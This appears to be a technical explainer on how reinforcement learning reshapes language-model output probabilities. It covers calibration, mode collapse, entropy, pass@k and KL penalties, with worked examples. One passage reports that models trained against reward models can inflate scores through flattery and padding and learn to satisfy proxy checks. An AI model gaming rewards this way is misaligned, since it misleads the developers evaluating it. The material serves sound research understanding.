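# What a language model's output probabilities mean after reinforcement learning

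## What a token probability is and what it can be trained to be

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Developers first train the network on a huge body of existing text, and at that stage its probabilities estimate how text continues. They then train it further to behave as an assistant. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and the training program adjusts the network to make high-scoring responses more likely. The network still outputs a probability for every token, but researchers disagree about whether these probabilities still estimate anything and, if so, what. Anyone who uses them as confidence scores is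 assuming an answer to that question.

### From scores to probabilities

For each token in the vocabulary the network first outputs a real number, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $u$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(w)=\frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words after the text "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the 0.3 gap between the logits for "all" and "the" makes "all" $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as likely as "the".

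To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Whoever runs the model can first reshape the distribution by dividing every logit by a number τ, called the temperature. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words nearly equally likely. Dividing the logits by τ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, so the ranking of the tokens never changes. The temperature is a setting of the generating program and doesn't change the trained network, whose own probabilities are those at τ = 1.

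The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, each computed given everything before it:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(z_t\mid x, z_{<t})$$

If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Programs usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so the terms "log-probability" and "logprob" are common. The formula also works on text that the model did not write. For example, the 2026 paper *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* fixes the responses in advance and computes their probability under different models.

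A language model assigns probability to strings of tokens, but the same claim can be worded in many ways. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) points out that a model divides probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", although both report the same event. One can add up the probabilities of the different phrasings, but then someone has to decide how to count "probably heads".

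### Why prediction training yields frequencies

The first stage of training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which at each position in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the training text contains 100 passages that begin "The coin landed on", of which 75 continue with "heads" and 25 with "tails". A model that puts probability $p$ on "heads" and the rest on "tails" then has an average loss of

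$$-0.75\ln p-0.25\ln(1-p)$$

At $p$ = 0.5 this comes to 0.693. At 0.75 it is 0.562, the lowest value it can take. At 0.99 it climbs to 1.159, because the 25 "tails" passages have become very expensive, and at $p$ = 1 it is infinite. The same holds for any number of tokens. If $q$ stands for the frequencies in the data, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_w q(w)\ln p(w)=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

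The first part, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise. So the best possible output is the frequency in the data.

A real network only approximates this, since most long passages occur once or never and it has to generalize from similar ones. Also, how often something appears in text can differ from how often it occurs in the world. Wagner and Abend cite work in which language models tended to call bananas green, presumably because people seldom bother to write that a banana is yellow.

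Cross-entropy belongs to a wider family. A scoring rule assigns a penalty $S(P,y)$ to a probability forecast $P$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the rule proper if, when outcomes really follow a distribution $Q$, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than $Q$ itself:

$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for every }P\text{ and }Q$$

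The rule is strictly proper if only $P=Q$ reaches the minimum. (Some authors flip the sign, so that higher is better.) The two rules that matter most for language models are the logarithmic score and, for a yes-or-no event with $y$ equal to 1 or 0, the Brier score:

$$S_{\log}(P,y)=-\log p(y)\qquad\qquad S_{\mathrm{Brier}}(P,y)=(p-y)^2$$

If the event has true probability $q$, the expected Brier score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. Without the squaring, the penalty is the absolute error $|p-y|$, and its expected value is $q+p(1-2q)$. When $q$ is above one half, this decreases as $p$ rises to 1, so a forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 100%.

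In statistics, $Q$ in this inequality is the distribution of the data, and minimising the average score fits a model to it. With the logarithmic score, this is maximum likelihood. In economics, $Q$ is what a forecaster believes, and a proper rule gives a rational forecaster no reason to report anything else. Philosophers use the term "credence" for a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. Because the mathematics is the same in both cases, a good score under a proper rule is evidence that a probability fits the outcomes, but does not by itself establish that anyone holds a credence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 paper, uses the Brier score to grade language models' predictions of events, and some developers now use proper rules as training rewards.

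A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose one bin has 600 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and 80% of them are correct. Another has 400 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, and 55% of them are correct. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

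A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 70% of its answers right and assigns each a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ordering scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, as does the model in the example. However, the AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged but can make the ECE much worse. A claim that training "damaged confidence" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two measures got worse.

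### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first stage, produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush" and then with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

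Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training the model on them with the same cross-entropy loss, usually computed only on the response tokens. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, was fine-tuned on the order of 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other language models.

With reinforcement learning the vocabulary changes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the reward is the number that training tries to raise. For a language model the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is nothing other than the softmax output. Because the reward usually arrives only when the response is complete, Lambert treats the whole response as a single action; the two descriptions fit together, since the probability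 of the response is the product of its token probabilities. In place of a loss on given text, the aim is now

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $r(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers often subtract a cost for moving too far from the reference model, the one from which this stage starts.

The reward can come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices and then do all the scoring. *Rufus-Air*, a 2026 recipe for training an open model, uses RLHF for open-ended quality, which no program could check. It takes only the prompts from its preference data, not the human-approved responses, so this stage provides no text whose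 frequencies the model could match.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program marks each response, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution of a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) prefers RLVR because every prompt in its training set allows such a check, which avoids the noise of a reward model. Rewards from either source can differ from the goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that models can raise their scores from a reward model through flattery and padding, and that if a program checks a stand-in for the goal, the model will learn to satisfy the stand-in.

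The order of these stages varies, and a stage can be repeated. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR famous, went through a small round of supervised training, a long run of RLVR, another supervised round on about 800,000 examples, and then reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and merge them into one. A released model's probabilities have usually been shaped by several training objectives, and only some of those objectives are optimized when the probabilities match frequencies.

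### Three targets for one coin

Wagner and Abend use a coin biased towards heads to distinguish the possible targets. The model outputs a probability for "heads". Suppose that the coin lands heads in 60% of tosses, and that people who write about it mention heads in 75% of cases. Such a skew is realistic enough, given the evidence Wagner and Abend cite that language models favour heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair.

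A model of the text should put a probability of 0.75 on "heads", while a model of the coin should put 0.60 on it. A model that scores a point only for calling the next toss correctly should put probability 1 on "heads", because any probability on "tails" lowers its expected score. The table shows how each setting performs on three measures. The last column assumes that the model samples its call from its own probabilities.

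| Target | Probability of "heads" | Average cross-entropy on the text | Expected Brier score on the coin | Share of tosses called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often text says "heads" | 0.75 | **0.562** | 0.263 | 55% |
| How often the coin lands heads | 0.60 | 0.612 | **0.240** | 52% |
| Best single guess | 1.00 | infinite | 0.400 | **60%** |

The model trained for each target does best on that target's measure and is beaten on the other two. The model that gives the coin's exact odds is the worst of the three at calling tosses. The model that calls tosses best gives a probability of 1.00, which would be a very poor forecast if someone read it as the chance of heads. More data or a larger network would not close these gaps, because the targets differ.

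If every writer saw the toss and always reported it, "heads" would appear in the text as often as the coin landed heads. If the writers had to predict the toss unseen, the two frequencies would match only if the writers knew the right odds and also predicted heads at random 60% of the time. Somebody who wants to be right has no reason to randomize like this, although Wagner and Abend concede that people do add some randomness to their choices even when predicting.

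The wording of a prompt alone can change what a token's probability should be. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often "are" follows those words in text. Suppose the prompt instead quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next. If "are" is the most common continuation, it is the correct answer, and its probability should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend therefore object to studies that treat a mismatch between the two probabilities as a defect in the model.

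Supervised fine-tuning still uses cross-entropy loss, so the best output still equals the frequencies in the data. But the data now consist of answers written by people who were trying to be right. Suppose a hundred people who know the coin lands heads 60% of the time are asked to call the next toss. If each gives the best guess, all hundred say "heads", and a model that fits these data perfectly puts probability 1 on "heads". Its output therefore no longer matches the coin's 60% chance of heads, even before reinforcement learning begins.

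The step is sound only if the hundred people agree. If the writers of the examples hold different views, a perfectly fitted model reproduces the distribution of their best guesses, so a probability of 0.7 on an answer means that seven in ten writers would have given it. That proportion is neither the answer's frequency in ordinary text nor the chance that it is correct. The argument also describes a model at the optimum of the loss. Fine-tuning on a modest set of examples may leave a network well short of that optimum, with much of the base model's distribution still in place, so how far a given model has moved has to be measured. Wagner and Abend conclude firmly that people who want the probability of an event should have the model write it out instead of using the logprobs.

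Reward training moves the probabilities one step further from frequencies. Each reward applies to a single response, and the plain objective doesn't require the probabilities over responses to match anything. Suppose a model assigns 0.97 to "heads" after RLVR. That could be the old text frequency after some sharpening, or a guess that training has nearly settled on. It could also carry information about the coin that a suitable correction would recover, or depend mostly on when the developers stopped the run. Which of the three targets, if any, do the probabilities track after reward training?

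## Why maximising reward concentrates probability on one answer

The plain reward objective aims at the best single guess, the target that put probability 1 on "heads" in the coin example. A question with three possible answers shows why. Suppose a washing machine displays a fault code. In past cases with this code the cause was a worn belt 50% of the time, a loose wire 30% of the time and a failed sensor 20% of the time, and nothing else in the prompt helps to tell the cases apart. A model names one cause and earns a reward of 1 if a mechanic confirms it, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is

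$$J=0.5\,p_{\text{belt}}+0.3\,p_{\text{wire}}+0.2\,p_{\text{sensor}}$$

If the base model fits the repair records perfectly, the policy starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its expected reward is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A policy that always answers "belt" has an expected reward of 0.5. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so moving 0.1 from "sensor" to "belt" adds 0.03 whatever the current probabilities are. Further moves keep raising the reward until "sensor" has probability 0. The same is true of "wire", so the maximum puts probability 1 on "belt".

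The logarithmic score behaves differently because each further increase in an answer's probability adds less to the score. The expected score rises at a rate equal to the answer's true chance divided by its current probability. When the model gives three answers their true chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, all three ratios equal 1, so moving probability between answers doesn't help. Changing the probabilities to 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 raises the expected reward from 0.38 to 0.476 but lowers the expected log score from −1.03 to −1.54.

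The two objectives lead to the same result on a single mathematics problem, since one answer is right and the rest are wrong. The results differ when the network can't distinguish problems that have different answers. Across such a group, each answer has a fractional average reward, as each cause of the fault code does.

### How the probabilities move

Real runs stop short of the maximum, so the route matters too. Training changes the network's weights and through them the logits. To keep the algebra short, suppose that training can adjust each logit $u_i$ separately. Raising one logit raises that answer's probability and lowers the others:

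$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial u_i}=p_k\big(\mathbf 1[k=i]-p_i\big)$$

The bracketed term $\mathbf 1[k=i]$ is 1 when $k$ and $i$ are the same answer and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the average reward $r_k$ of each answer and adding up gives the policy gradient:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u_i}=p_i r_i-p_i\sum_k p_k r_k=p_i(r_i-\bar r)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. At the start it is 0.38, so the gradient is 0.5 × 0.12 = +0.06 for "belt", 0.3 × (−0.08) = −0.024 for "wire" and 0.2 × (−0.18) = −0.036 for "sensor". The wire is to blame in 30% of cases, but its logit still falls because its expected reward of 0.30 is below the average of 0.38. In cross-entropy training from the same starting point, the gradient for each answer is its true chance minus the model's probability for it, which is zero for all three.

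The table shows four steps, each of which adds ten times the gradient to the logits. I chose this very large step size to keep the table short. The last column gives the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which measures how spread out the probabilities are and is zero when one answer has all the probability.

| Step | Belt | Wire | Sensor | Expected reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.380 | 1.03 |
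| 1 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.431 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.461 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.474 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.481 | 0.33 |

The chance that the belt is at fault stays at 0.5 throughout training, but the model's probability for that answer is 0.83 after two steps and 0.92 after four. This probability mostly reflects how long the model has been trained, so it is a poor forecast of whether the belt is at fault.

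The factor $p_i$ also makes the result depend on the starting point. Suppose the policy starts with probability 0.01 on "belt", 0.59 on "wire" and 0.40 on "sensor". The gradient is about +0.002 for "belt" and +0.022 for "wire", so the probability of the second-best answer grows much faster than that of the best one. With exact gradients, the policy would eventually concentrate on "belt", but a run of ordinary length could end with most of the probability on "wire".

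In practice the average rewards are unknown, so the training program estimates the gradient from samples. It raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. The popular algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It also divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, which introduces its own bias. If "belt" has probability 0.01, a group of eight responses will include it only about 8% of the time, and the other groups will give no direct evidence that it is a good answer.

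### When several answers are equally good

Linearity leaves ties open. If two answers always earn the same reward, every split between them has the same expected reward, yet trained models often end up giving just one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the factor $p_i$ in the gradient. Writing $a_i=r_i-\bar r$ for the advantage, they show that

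$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a prime number between 10 and 14, and the model gives "11" with probability 0.4, "13" with 0.3 and the wrong answer "12" with 0.3. Both primes have an advantage of 0.3, but the logit of "11" rises at a rate of 0.12 and that of "13" at 0.09. The gap between their probabilities therefore widens, which makes the next update more uneven.

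Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is unavoidable. In the prime example the ratio does grow, but more slowly than exponentially, because the average reward approaches 1 as "12" disappears, which shrinks both advantages towards zero. Solving the equations gives 71% for "11" and 28% for "13" by the time "12" is down to 1%. The split reaches 90% to 10% only once "12" has fallen to 0.03%. If training ran forever, "11" would end up with all the probability, but a finite run could stop with a good deal of probability on both "11" and "13".

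Sinha and colleagues attribute the rich-get-richer effect to the expected-reward objective itself, but it comes from taking plain gradient steps on the logits. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, consider an ideal update that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for distance from the current policy. They prove that this update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor. Under it, "11" and "13" keep their ratio of four to three and end at 57% and 43%, so the objective allows equally rewarded answers to keep their relative probabilities.

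Even the ideal update can concentrate probability in practice, because the program estimates it from samples. Suppose two tied answers start at 0.5 each, and chance moves the policy to 0.6 and 0.4, with either answer equally likely to gain. The average probability of each answer is still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, under a condition on the curvature of the entropy, expected entropy falls if the updates have zero mean but nonzero variance. In one of their experiments, every response gets a reward of −1, so the most frequent responses are punished most. Although this should tend to spread the probabilities out, the theorem predicts that entropy will still fall on average, through rare but large drops. Such drops occurred in the experiment.

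Biologists call this combination selection and drift. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a noisy version of the replicator equation, which describes how types spread in a population, for the solutions that a model generates during RLVR. A solution's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times a fitness-like term, plus noise from the choice of data and batch. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) applies similar thinking to traits that many responses share. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and its main concern is misaligned traits. The paper doesn't study confidence, but if a confident tone happens to accompany correct answers in training, this kind of selection should spread the tone to questions where it is unwarranted.

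### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome, treating that probability as a constant when taking the gradient. They call this inverse probability scaling. A common outcome then gets a smaller reward each time it appears, which cancels the advantage of appearing often. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

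and it vanishes when each probability equals the outcome's share of the total reward. For the fault code the rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1, so a policy that starts at those numbers stays there. The gradient is in fact identical to that of cross-entropy training. This agreement depends on exactly one answer being right each time. If two repairs would fix a machine with chances 0.9 and 0.6, the scaled objective settles at 0.6 and 0.4, which are neither repair's chance of working. And for the fault code, the policy gives up reward to keep its spread, earning 0.38 when it could earn 0.5.

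With GRPO, the method divides each sample's reward by the share of samples in its group that reached the same outcome, with a floor on that share to prevent extreme values. Sinha and colleagues tested it on Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, using puzzles with several valid answers, such as finding every causal graph consistent with some observations. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the scaled version raised the proportion of valid answers recovered from 16% to 44% on the causal task, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing 3D shapes, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean expressions.

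The method requires a program that can recognise when two responses give the same outcome, which is easy for causal graphs but hard for essays. Its results also depend on its settings. On the causal task, the recovery rate was 18% with groups of four samples and between 26% and 44% with larger groups. Within each outcome, the policy can still collapse onto a few ways of reaching it. In a small grid experiment with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, ordinary GRPO almost always ended up at the destination with more paths. The scaled version visited both about equally often but used only a few of the paths. For a language model, an answer's share of the probability could therefore be meaningful even if the probability of any particular derivation is not.

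### Entropy during RLVR

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how fast probability concentrates in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. They trained each on mathematics or coding problems for 2,400 steps, with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty, and tracked the average entropy of the next-token distribution. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, 94% of the fall in entropy and 93% of the gain in accuracy had occurred.

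Their explanation generalises the fault-code arithmetic. For a small step of size η, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln p_i,\;p_i a_i\big)$$

where the covariance weights each answer by its probability. Entropy falls when likely answers are also the ones with high advantage. For the first step in the fault example with η = 1, the formula gives a fall of 0.0155 and direct calculation gives 0.0165. If only "sensor" earned a reward, its logit would rise while the other two fell, and entropy would increase until "sensor" became dominant. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the same reversal. In Cui and colleagues' runs the covariance stayed mostly positive, and was higher on easy prompts. The entropy collapse is thus partly a result of a good starting point, since the base models' likely answers tended to be the right ones.

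Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve, $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, to accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$. Using only the first 36 steps of a run, they predicted accuracy over the next 200 with typical errors of about one percentage point. If the curve holds generally, a model gains accuracy only by losing entropy, and its accuracy reaches a ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. They warn that other groups had seen different patterns with other models and methods.

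Entropy often falls as accuracy rises, but a model can improve without its output probabilities becoming so concentrated. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its initial level. Entropy dipped early, then returned to around that level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on instruction following, and was fairly weak on most of the mathematics tests.

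How much spread remains depends partly on technical settings. Many RLVR algorithms limit, or "clip", how far an update can change a token's probability, often to a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Under the upper limit, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that clipping changes entropy even with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness. Training data also matters. Jin and colleagues found that smaller training sets led to lower entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000. So two models can be about equally accurate and still differ in how concentrated their probabilities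 are.

Developers mostly want to preserve entropy so that training can keep finding new solutions. Cui and colleagues proposed restricting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe*, a guide to these methods in the open-source training library's documentation, reports an average gain of 6.4 points over GRPO for Qwen2.5-32B and 2.0 points for the 7B model. But *What Broke & Why* reports that one version, Clip-Cov, slowed some collapses without preventing them. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy zigzagged, so high entropy alone does not show that the probabilities carry useful information.

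### Whether training only sharpens the base model

Concentration makes a single attempt more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR also lets a model solve problems that were out of the base model's reach. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

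Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average accuracy (pass@1) rises from 16% to about 48%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 61% because the trained model usually fails to solve the hard problem even in 256 attempts.

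Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. With 32-billion-parameter models on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the base model's pass@128 was about nine points higher than the trained model's. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could, and it already gave relatively high probability to the trained model's solutions.

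Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had answered. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but it still trailed on pass@k. A higher temperature therefore can't be relied on to recover the lost solutions, because training had changed which solutions were likely as well as how peaked the distribution was. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the loss in problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where training can reinforce a common wrong approach and eliminate a rare correct one.

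In their reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the measurements but dispute what they imply. They point out that training typically samples eight responses per problem. If one of them is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8 and pass@256 is already practically 1. Further updates on that problem can't improve pass@256, but they continue to concentrate the distribution. In a 20-epoch run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last 15 epochs raised average accuracy on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

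Chen and colleagues also found that early in training the model began to solve some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it stopped solving a larger number of others. When they updated the model only on problems with no correct response among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is the best evidence in their paper against the view that RLVR can only narrow what a model solves. Their saturation argument is slightly too strong, because a problem with a 1% success rate will sometimes yield a correct response among eight, but its pass@256 is 92%, so it can still improve somewhat.

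Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every solution has some probability under the base model, and 256 failed attempts show only that this probability is low. A solution with a base probability of one in 100,000 would almost never appear in 256 attempts. If training raised that probability to one half, a strict reader could call the change sharpening, but for anyone using the model it would be a new ability.

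In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict whether the product of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, is positive or negative. A quarter of the training examples showed the product worked out step by step, and the rest gave only the final answer. The networks learned to work step by step but could only guess when answering directly, and they used each format about as often as it appeared in the training data. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, they answered directly and scored about 50%.

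Reinforcement learning then raised greedy accuracy from the level of guessing to 100% after very few examples. The long method is always right and the short one is right half the time, so keeping only correct responses raises the long method's share from 25% to 40% in one round. Tsilivis and colleagues find that greedy decoding switches to the long method once its share passes about a third. Prediction training alone had not raised the share that far after roughly ten million examples. The networks already had the long method, so reinforcement learning only had to concentrate probability on it.

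By 2026 the two camps agree that long runs of standard RLVR tend to lower pass@k at large $k$. They still disagree about how much new ability the decline hides and whether better training would reveal it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome the lack of signal from problems where the model samples no correct answer. The experiments by Yue et al. and Chen et al. used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't establish a limit for much larger models or longer runs.

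*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that, on arithmetic, RLVR improves behaviour by changing the final output distribution without reshaping the network's internal representations of reasoning errors. If this holds for other tasks, a model's internal representations could still contain information about its likely mistakes after its output probabilities no longer do.

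## What a penalty for departing from the original model preserves

Many developers try to limit the concentration of probability by charging the policy for moving away from the reference model. They measure the distance by the KL divergence and multiply it by a strength β. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

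This objective is no longer linear in the policy's probabilities, so its optimum can spread probability over several answers. To find it, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. When this replaces the reward in the objective, the reference model cancels out:

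$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. When β is large, π* stays close to the reference model, and when β is small, π* puts most of the probability on the responses with the highest reward.

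For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the original model. The penalty therefore determines how probability is split between equally rewarded outputs, which the plain reward objective leaves open. In the earlier prime-number example, "11" and "13" would keep their ratio of four to three at any β above zero.

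Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested this on a toy problem with 100 actions, in which two separate regions earned the same reward. GRPO covered both regions at every penalty weight β above zero. They also tested self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees a correct solution and acts as the teacher. It collapsed onto whichever region the starting policy slightly favoured, at every value of β. Its optimal policy reweights the original model's probabilities by how much seeing a sampled solution makes each response more likely, which favours responses that resemble common solutions.

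Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained a small language model on a harder task, finding paths through graphs, and it kept less of its variety. Every run included a KL penalty, but solutions from GRPO training still showed fairly low diversity until the researchers added a reward for using different routes. Some valid routes were longer and harder than others, so different success rates may explain part of the loss of diversity.

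### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood of some evidence, and π* is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then $e^r$ is the probability that the text is inoffensive, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Sampling from the reference model and accepting each text with probability $e^r$ would produce the same distribution without any training.

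A real network may be unable to represent the posterior exactly, but the second expression for $J$ shows that maximising the penalised reward means looking for the policy with the smallest divergence from π*. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference. On this view the penalty brings the prior into the problem, and without it the policy collapses. Korbak and colleagues illustrate the collapse with an example from Khalifa and colleagues, in which a model earns 1 point for any text containing the word "Paris". Endless different texts would qualify with a single mention, but the trained model mentions Paris as often as it can.

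Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without a divergence penalty leads to collapse. Generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence but is not reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They take this as evidence that the divergence accounts for the success of RLHF. They recommend that developers first choose the distribution they want and then work out how to approximate it, since a run can fail at either step.

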